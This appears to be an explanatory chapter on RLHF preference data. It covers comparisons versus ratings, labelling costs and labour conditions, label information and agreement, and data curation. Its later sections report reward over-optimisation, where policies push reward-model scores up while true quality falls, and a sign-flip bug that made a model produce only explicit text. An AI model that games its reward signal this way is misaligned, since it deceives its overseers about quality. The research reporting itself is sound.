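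A judge can recognise the better answer only if they can see what is wrong with the other. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent, detailed and wrong about the number of electors. The reward models scored the wrong reply much higher, and their other confident mistakes were similar. Answer B in the deposit case poses the same problem, because a labeller who doesn't know the local deadline couldn't write the correct advice and probably couldn't spot the error either.

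### Are comparisons better than scores?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they used comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They offered this as experience and did not report a measurement.

In a related experiment, the reward model learned from the exact total reward of each clip instead of from choices between two clips. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better. On Atari, the two methods gave quite different results from game to game, but neither was consistently better. The likely explanation is that rewards on the robot tasks vary a lot in size, which makes the exact total hard to predict, whereas the Atari version reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

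No humans took part in the experiment. A program supplied both the scores and the comparisons, so fatigue, carelessness and inconsistency could not have affected either. The experiment shows that comparisons can be easier for a neural network to learn from even when the scores are perfect. It doesn't show that humans are better at comparing than scoring, although people often read it that way.

Ziegler and colleagues at first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, and an appendix to their paper describes what went wrong. They accepted that a rating can carry more information than a choice. But two good labellers would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust one person's numbers to match another's. Scores tended to bunch around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by giving everything a 7. Scores also drifted as the policy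 improved, because labellers got used to better texts and became harder to please. The same text might earn an 8 in the first week and a 6 in the third. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because the labeller doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 7 means.

These difficulties are real but largely come from managing a workforce, and researchers kept using scores when it suited them. Stiennon and colleagues rated their finished models on a seven-point scale, partly because summaries of very different lengths were hard to compare directly. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same period as InstructGPT, learned from ratings instead of comparisons.

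For years, public datasets contained either ratings or comparisons, so nobody could use them to settle which kind of data trained better reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this directly in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Three to five labellers looked at each pair of answers. They rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. Ties were not allowed. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as better.

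| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The best model trained on scores and the best one trained on comparisons alone were 0.3 points apart, which is too little to favour either. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than whether the training uses everything the labellers recorded. Plain choices, the kind of data most of the projects described earlier kept, did worst of the options in the table.

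The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but when two answers had the same helpfulness score, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to show such differences, which may be why using both scores and preferences gave the best result. It also helps to explain why the researchers got disappointing reward models when they turned scores into comparisons by subtraction, since subtracting equal scores gives zero and so shows no preference.

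Some features of the test probably favoured one method or the other. Labellers saw both answers while scoring, so their scores were already partly comparisons, and scores for answers seen alone might have been worse. On the other hand, the comparison models trained on less data, because the researchers discarded the roughly three in ten pairs on which labellers disagreed too much or had no preference on average. After this filtering, labellers agreed more closely on comparisons than on helpfulness scores, but the filter had removed the hardest cases. It remains plausible that people compare more consistently than they score, but this is not a clean test of that claim.

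The quality of the labelling seems to matter more than whether people rate answers or compare them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results on the part of RewardBench that tests whether models can tell good answers from excellent ones. Reward models trained on several older datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons, got no more than 60% right, where guessing would get 50%. The same kind of model trained on NVIDIA's ratings got more than 80%.

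For its larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset in 2025, NVIDIA kept to pairs and trained its reward models on comparisons weighted by strength of preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues had dropped pairs in 2024 with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Like DPO, KTO trains the policy directly, making good answers more probable and bad ones less probable relative to the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. However, many of their labels came from splitting existing comparisons into one good and one bad answer, so this mainly tested the training method rather than labels collected from users.

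### Making a few judgements go a long way

Of the three arguments, the one for a learned reward has the strongest support. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that a reward model reduced human interaction by a factor of about 1,000. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, training used 5,000 human choices, and the policy produced 2 million texts, or 400 for each choice.

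Developers can also reduce the number of human comparisons they need by first training the reward model on public data that reflects people's preferences. Askell and colleagues used data such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and edits that Wikipedia users had quickly reversed. Large models then needed fewer comparisons to learn a new set of preferences, and the benefit was visible with as few as 500 pairs.

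A given set of judgements generalises only so far. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in their 2017 experiments, the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A reward model trained only on a beginner's play has little data on the situations that a better player reaches. The remedy is on-policy data, which means comparisons between answers from the current policy or a closely related one.

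The benefit of collecting new comparisons during training depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that comparisons of the original model's outputs were good enough for changing the style of a text. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained with new comparisons about 65% of the time. But continuous collection made label quality hard to control, since a bad worker's choices could enter the training before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues then did. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week.

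Training a policy too hard against a reward model can also make the reward model's scores unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model's predictions kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. Anthropic's researchers tested for the same problem by training two reward models on separate halves of their data. They trained a policy with one and checked it with the other. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores.

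Training spreads a mistake as widely as a good judgement. During one run at OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward and of the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

Comparing DPO with ordinary RLHF helps show how much the separate reward model contributes. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with both approaches and tested it on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The model scored 55.7 before this training, about 53 after each of three versions of DPO, and 58.6 and 85.0 after two reinforcement learning algorithms that used the reward model. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the reward model was trained on helpfulness scores as well as comparisons, and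 the highest-scoring model also wrote longer answers. Even so, the results fit the idea that a reward model helps by scoring new answers that no person has seen.

### How comparisons became the usual method

The experiments gave developers good reasons to use human judgements after demonstrations and to train a reward model on those judgements, but much weaker reasons to collect them as comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested the use of comparisons directly seven years after the backflip experiment, when the practice was already well established.

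People were asked to compare partly because a small group of researchers carried the method from one project to the next. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and all three OpenAI papers on language that followed it. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper, the first two of those language papers and both of the Anthropic ones. Each project improved the labelling, the models or the range of tasks, and kept the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues explained in a footnote why they had collected comparisons instead of scores, citing one study of how to evaluate dialogue.

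Researchers then built tools and datasets for pairwise comparisons. OpenAI published its summary comparisons and Anthropic its helpfulness comparisons, so other researchers could train reward models without hiring annotators. DPO takes pairs as its input. RewardBench, which had ranked more than 140 reward models by October 2024, tests each one on pairs. A team that preferred to collect scores would have had to build more of its own tools and data, which probably kept many teams using comparisons whatever the merits of the alternatives.

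The researchers who established the method were open to alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient" signal, and suggested that labellers could edit a model's answers or write criticisms of them. Stiennon and colleagues made similar suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues thought that a labeller might describe what was wrong with a summary. Two people who disagree about which of several flawed summaries is best may still agree that the flaws each has found are real.

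## What a human comparison costs

In 2017, a human comparison cost less than one US cent. In 2026, one usually costs $1 or more, and some cost over $10. The price has risen partly because developers now hire specialists at much higher wages, but more because a judgement that once took a few seconds can now take several minutes.

### What goes into the price

The labour cost of one usable comparison is

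cost = (hourly wage × hours per label × labels per pair) ÷ share accepted

Most developers buy comparisons from vendors, which recruit labellers, deliver their work and add a margin to the cost.

Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to compare two answers to a coding question. That label costs $10. If reviewers reject 20% of the labels, the developer pays for ten to get eight, so each usable label costs $12.50 before the vendor's margin. The time and rejection rate are invented, but the wage is realistic. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs*, a page that collects job advertisements from many platforms, showed a median of $60 an hour on 5 December 2026.

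Small changes in method can change the cost a lot. NVIDIA's researchers had at least three people judge each pair, which would raise the cost in this example to $37.50. If the vendor then kept 30% of what the developer paid, the price would be about $54. Rankings lower the cost. If the programmer spent an hour ranking nine answers, the developer would get 36 pairs for $60, or $1.67 a pair before rejections, although those pairs contain less information than 36 separate judgements.

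The formula also assumes that somebody pays the labeller for rejected work. If a platform refuses to, the developer may pay less, but only because the labeller did that work unpaid.

### Why the price rose

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of their Atari experiments in a footnote. About 5,000 labels took five hours of work, or 3.6 seconds each, and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. Computing cost about $25 for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip. The researchers concluded that using even fewer labels would bring diminishing returns, because the two costs were already similar.

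Their estimate covered only the time spent judging, and the contractors may have earned more than the minimum wage. Even with such corrections, it would be well below current prices. Lambert puts a piece of human preference data in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent.

In the programmer example, most of the increase in cost comes from time. Ten minutes is 167 times as long as 3.6 seconds, while $60 an hour is only about eight times the minimum wage of $7.25. Even a lawyer on $400 an hour earns only 55 times the minimum wage. With rejected labels adding another quarter to the cost, the programmer's label is about 1,700 times as expensive as a label in 2017.

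Labellers need more time partly because they have more to read. The clips of 2017 lasted one or two seconds. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper about its chat models of that name, an answer averaged 35 tokens (words or pieces of words) in OpenAI's summary data, 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 234 in Meta's own. Meta's labellers also held longer conversations, so the conversation and one answer came to about 800 tokens. The second answer brought the total to over 1,000, or perhaps 750 words. Reading that at 250 words a minute takes three minutes, which would cost 36 cents at the minimum wage. The length of the text alone can therefore make a label fifty times as expensive as one in 2017.

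The questions are harder too. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen over, but a labeller who wants to check answer B's fourteen-day deadline has to find out where the tenant lives and look up the law there. This is one reason to hire specialists, who aren't always more expensive. A housing lawyer paid $120 an hour who spots the false deadline in two minutes costs $4. A general labeller paid $15 an hour who spends twenty minutes looking it up costs $5 and may still get it wrong.

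These differences add up when a developer needs a lot of comparisons:

| Basis for the price | One comparison | A million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, at minimum wage | $0.0072 | $7,200 |
| Lambert's lower figure for 2026 | $1 | $1 million |
| Lambert's higher figure for 2026 | $10 | $10 million |
| The programmer, one label per pair | $12.50 | $12.5 million |
| The programmer, three labels per pair | $37.50 | $37.5 million |

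Cheaper work is still available, and the figure for one reward model from 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, is $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

### How Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons

A million comparisons is a realistic number for a large developer. Meta collected 1,418,091 for Llama 2, which would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million or more at Lambert's prices for 2026. Its labellers wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches averaging about 100,000. If each comparison took ten minutes, a batch that size would need about 420 full-time workers for the week, which helps explain why developers use vendors.

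Meta had started by buying demonstrations but stopped after 27,540. Its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones labellers had written, so they decided to put more of the labelling effort into comparisons.

Meta spread the labelling over many weeks because it needed fresh on-policy data before each new round of training. As the answers improved, the pairs became harder to judge, and labellers marked more of them as nearly equal. On the helpfulness test, Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the labellers' choice 81% of the time when they had called one answer "significantly better", but 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. A developer probably pays at least as much for one of these later labels as for an early one, and learns less from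 it.

However, a reward model may still learn something general about what people prefer from older comparisons. Meta also trained its reward models on public comparisons, many of them between answers from quite different models, and saw no harm.

### Contracts, discarded batches and delays

The price of a label leaves out much of what a developer pays for. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers comparisons every week for six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks to find out how labellers have understood the instructions and to correct misunderstandings, and expects to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

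A budget of $500,000 buys 50,000 comparisons at $10 each. If the vendor delivers them in six equal batches and the first two are unusable, about 33,000 comparisons are left, and each usable one has cost $15.

The developer also has to be ready when the work begins. Labellers need a working model to produce the answers, and the developer needs training systems and tests to check whether each batch has helped. A team doing this for the first time may not have these ready, but the contract keeps running, and labellers spend its last weeks comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Postponing is difficult because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding. Data that the team can't use promptly goes stale, and Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data has never contributed to a final model. Demonstrations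 are less urgent because they aren't tied to a particular version of the model.

Vendors have often had the stronger position in these deals. Lambert writes that they are short of labellers and give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names. They may discount the first batches to win business. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid customers to publish what they make with the data. That may be one reason that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

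### From crowd workers to professionals

Thousands of people working through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote and rated answers for ChatGPT, according to a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, translated into Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026). The resulting chatbots sounded clever but were not reliable enough for a lot of work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to spell out what good work in their field looks like.

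Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match software engineers abroad with technology companies, using AI interviews. AI developers kept asking whether it could find experts to produce training data, so it made that its business. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

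PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that also recruits people for academic studies. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), a column from February, reported even higher top pay.

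Typical offers are much lower. The median of 3,262 advertised rates in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 an hour in early December 2026. Pay also depends heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists jobs in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour with Surge AI and $24 with Volga Partners. Part of that gap may reflect different jobs within a broad category, but in the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one.

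An advertised hourly rate doesn't show how many hours of work a person gets. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to AI Productivity, a news site. If that is right, 30,000 contractors share about $10.5 million a week, an average of $350 each, or seven hours of work at $50 an hour.

Estimates of what AI laboratories spend in total are rough. Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $450 million a year in October 2025. Dzieza reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write grading standards. Neither figure is for comparisons alone. Vendors also sell demonstrations, rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) and tests of finished models, so a growing budget for human data doesn't necessarily mean that developers are buying more comparisons.

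### Low pay and short projects

The move towards professionals has not ended low-paid work. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, across 40,903 tasks. They earned a median of $3.76 an hour, not counting the time they spent finding tasks, writing to clients and managing payments. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Time magazine reported that the contractor Sama paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review violent and abusive text for OpenAI. These workers labelled text for a filter and did not compare answers, but their labels went into the same product.

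The most detailed recent evidence on data workers' conditions in the United States comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published with the campaign group TechEquity. The report draws on a survey of 160 data workers, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. Three unpaid hours a week reduce the median worker's effective wage from $15 an hour to about $13.60, and eight reduce it to about $11.80. More than half also took unpaid tests to qualify for work.

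The researchers recruited people through social media and workers' own networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents rated search results or moderated content instead of comparing chatbot answers. The survey is stronger evidence that these problems exist at many vendors than it is of how common they are.

Projects can also end without warning. Dzieza's feature follows a woman it calls Katya (not her real name), who lost her work in content marketing to AI and took a job with Mercor. She wrote example questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, which took hours each time, for a client whose name she never learned. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with training due to start 45 minutes after she signed. She evaluated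 conversations between a chatbot and its users until she had to sleep.

A larger project ended in a similar way. Mercor shut down a project for Meta that had employed some 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Futurism's *Short Changed*. One contractor said that managers had kept stressing how happy the client was. Mercor offered the workers places on another project, but AI Productivity reports that it paid $16 an hour instead of $21. The company explained that the new project had steadier work and let people work more hours.

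Another vendor, Mindrift, advertised more than 5,770 jobs between March and July 2025, while many people it had already taken on waited weeks or months for a task. In response to an investigation by the Pulitzer Center (2025), which funds journalism, Mindrift said these were "gigs" and not jobs. That fairly describes freelance work, but it also means that workers bear the cost of keeping a large pool of labellers ready for the next contract.

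### How working conditions can change a label

These conditions may affect which answer a labeller chooses, so they matter to developers as well as to workers. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had tasks with an expected completion time, and more than half of that group thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Another had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. On some projects a task expired when the time ran out, and the worker received nothing.

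Time limits help protect vendors that pay by the hour from people who work slowly on purpose. But a limit that is too short rewards quick judgements. In the deposit case, a labeller can see within a minute that answer B is longer and warmer, but checking its deadline might take ten. If the labeller has only five minutes, it makes sense to judge the answers on length and warmth.

Unclear grading may have a similar effect. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards they had to meet were completely clear, and several said that reviewers rejected their work without explaining why. One business specialist said that a reviewer with no expertise in the subject had marked down an answer, and that managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing. Some platforms give only vague reasons for suspending people, apparently to avoid helping cheats, but this also prevents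 honest workers from correcting their mistakes. Under these rules, a labeller's safest strategy is to guess what the reviewer would choose. Labellers may then agree more often without being right more often, and a developer who measures quality by agreement would mistake this for an improvement.

Instructions can also affect what a labeller ignores. According to the union's report, Google used to encourage its raters to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows nothing about tenancy law would then judge answer B on its tone and clarity and ignore the false deadline.

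The survey did not measure label accuracy, so the size of these effects is unknown. A simple calculation shows why they could matter. Suppose labellers who check the deadline pick A 90% of the time, and those who don't check pick it 30% of the time because B is friendlier. If everyone checks, the Bradley–Terry model puts A 2.2 points ahead. If half of them check, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its lead falls to 0.4. If a third check, the two answers tie. If fewer than a third check, the reward model learns to score B, the answer with the false deadline, higher than A.

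Paying for the check would help, and ten extra minutes cost $2.50 at the survey's median wage. Buying more labels under the same conditions would only make the developer more certain of the wrong result, because the errors are all in the same direction.

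## How much more comparisons improve a model

Extra comparisons usually improve a reward model, but each further gain of the same size takes several times as many comparisons as the last one. If the labels are poor, extra comparisons may not help. When one company added 12 million unchecked comparisons to its training data, its reward model did not improve.

### The information in one label

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. It carries the full bit only if both answers were equally likely to be better and the labeller never makes mistakes. If labellers pick the answer the developer would want with probability p, each label carries

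1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At 75% accuracy that is about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of a perfect label. At 90% it is 0.53, and at 50% it is zero.

A developer who can afford three labels could put them all on one pair or spread them over three. If the labellers are 75% accurate and err independently, the majority of three labels on one pair is right 84% of the time and carries about 0.37 bits of information. Single labels on three different pairs carry about 0.57 bits in total. Keeping the vote counts raises the figure for one pair only to 0.45 bits, because a 3–0 vote is right 96% of the time but a 2–1 vote is right 75% of the time, the same as a single label.

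This assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond its label. If a specialist charges $30 to write a prompt and $10 to label a pair of answers, $120 buys either three pairs with one label each, which give 0.57 bits, or two pairs with three labels each, which give 0.75 bits from the majorities alone. Repeated labels are also useful when individual labels have to be reliable, as in a test set for choosing between reward models, and when the developer wants to find careless labellers. Repeated labels can't correct a mistake that most labellers share, such as missing the false deadline in answer B.

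### How often people agree

Developers usually can't check whether a preference is correct, so they measure how often labellers agree. Two labellers who are each right 75% of the time, and err independently, agree on 62.5% of pairs. By the same reasoning, if two labellers agree on 72% of pairs, each is right about 83% of the time, and each label carries about 0.35 bits of information.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On a subset of the summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that many disagreements arose because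 one person had missed something.

Ouyang and colleagues reported similar agreement rates for InstructGPT's wider range of requests: about 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group. Anthropic gave its crowd workers less guidance, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, which is close to the agreement rate expected between two labellers who are each right three times in four.

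Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with Stiennon's researchers from 72% to 77%. The increase is small partly because the researchers' own choices varied too. If everyone is right 83% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 92% of the time but matches a single researcher on only 78% of pairs, close to the observed 77%. The team still bought only one label for most pairs, so that it could label as many pairs as possible.

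Agreement does not seem to have risen much since then, although the tasks have changed. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options. All three agreed on 39% of samples, and two of the three agreed on another 53%.

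Some of the disagreement reflects different values, but some of it is one person's inconsistency, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

The study of research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between its labellers as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. That seems too low. Two labellers can disagree because either one has made a mistake, but a model that had learned the intended order perfectly would disagree with a labeller only when the labeller was wrong. If labellers make errors independently, such a model would match about 83% of individual labels.

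### Diminishing returns

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. At $10 each, the 64,000 extra comparisons needed to reach 128,000 would cost $640,000 and, if the trend continued, raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

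Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, covered a wider range by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labels, then used those models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The large model scored the chosen answers, and the scores rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 3,000 brings the same improvement as increasing them from 3,000 to 18,000, or from 18,000 to about 130,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

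Aouad and colleagues' explanation is that learning from comparisons resembles picking the best answer from a random pile. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. More comparisons let the developer search a larger pile, but each tenfold increase in its size helps less than the last.

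Training can also require a minimum number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, likewise replaced people with a large reward model, and found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tested did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The threshold must depend on the task, since 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

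### Twelve million pairs with almost no benefit

In these experiments, each reward model's labels came from one source. Public datasets combine labels from many sources with different standards. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Language models had written the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the data.

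In the first stage of checking, fewer than 20 annotators judged pairs by hand. A language model first described each task and what a good answer would need, and annotators could correct this description. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and used a language model to run any code. Other language models labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. They repeated this process for eight rounds and ended with about a million pairs.

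In the second, automatic stage, the researchers trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a public pair if its existing label matched the choice of this model and the choice of either the first-stage reward model or the language models. The two stages left 26 million pairs.

Each human label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, the team would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, these would have cost $8,000 to $84,000. Some researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost of the work was higher.

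Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured improvement mainly by the reward model's average score on public benchmarks such as RewardBench. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the one they had started with. The scores from the first stage show how much the checking mattered:

| What the researchers did with the pairs | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
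|---|---|---|
| Used them unchecked | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Removed pairs that failed automatic checks | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Removed pairs that failed human-guided checks | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Did the same, but reversed rejected labels and put those pairs back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The gain from reversing labels helps to explain why the unchecked pairs helped so little. People who examined a sample of the labels that the second stage had reversed agreed with 92% of the changes. Labels that repeatedly favour the wrong kind of answer do not cancel out in a large dataset the way random mistakes tend to.

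This may also explain why Stiennon and colleagues got the opposite result from filtering. Removing the less confident labels, or those from less reliable workers, did not improve their reward model and often made it worse. Their labels all came from people trained for one task, so even the weaker ones probably contained some information.

Human checking helped most when annotators could look things up. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Those who also saw the task description raised it by 1.1 points, and those who followed the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2. Each method used a different set of pairs, and the sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not reflect any real improvement. The 3.2-point gain is large enough to suggest that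 an annotator who looks up the deadline in answer B improves the reward model much more than one who only reads it.

The benchmark scores may overstate the improvement for ordinary requests. The annotators prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer and discarded those they couldn't decide, and the researchers noticed that benchmark pairs also tend to be clear-cut. The reward model also helped in actual training, though. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 40.9 after training with the new reward model. Training with an older Skywork reward model of the same size lowered the average to 31.6.

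### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also try to get more from each label by choosing the pairs carefully. In the simple reward model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the information from a comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that answer A wins. It also grows with the difference between the two answers' features. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one is 95% likely to win, so the first comparison gives about five times as much information, other things being equal.

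In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested this idea in a simulation. They assigned made-up true values to 100 items and used a formula to decide each comparison, with some randomness and some ties. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. It pairs items at random in the first round, selects the pairs with the highest P(1 − P) in later rounds, and stops when no informative pairs remain.

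When few comparisons were available, Swiss InfoGain's estimates followed the true values more closely than those of any other method. Random pairs analysed with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better. The paper gives the number of comparisons Swiss InfoGain used as about 550 in one place and fewer than 2,500 in another, but the 86% reduction it reports fits the higher figure.

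That is a large saving, but the simulated problem was easier than training a reward model. The simulation compared the same 100 items repeatedly. A developer has thousands of prompts, can only compare answers to the same prompt, and needs a reward model that works on new prompts. The simulated judges also had no shared biases. Swiss InfoGain needs the results of each round before it can choose the next pairs, which would be awkward for a vendor that delivers large weekly batches.

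Choosing the pairs that a reward model is unsure about can also fail because the model may give two answers an even chance either when it hasn't learned the difference or when there is hardly any difference to learn. One label carries about 0.7 bits about which answer is better if labellers would pick A 95% of the time, and none if they would split evenly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found many pairs with hardly any difference, including some where both answers asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in phrasing. A method that selects pairs using only the model's predicted probability would send these to labellers first. Better methods estimate how much a label would change the model, though that estimate depends on the model being roughly right already.

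A reward model can also be confident and wrong. If it wrongly scores answer B far above answer A, a method based on uncertainty will skip that pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from both the model's known mistakes on human-labelled pairs and cases where it was unsure.

### Higher scores, worse answers

When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies too hard, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. This is called over-optimisation.

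Random error explains part of the gap between an answer's score and its true quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because high-scoring answers tend to have errors in their favor. This makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but Gao and colleagues point out that it can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes, which can happen when the policy starts writing answers unlike any that people compared, such as one with forty numbered steps.

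Measuring this precisely with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each small model and checked the results with the large one. In one set of tests they picked the answer with the highest score from n attempts. In another they used reinforcement learning. True quality followed these curves:

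best of n: quality gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: quality gain = d(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

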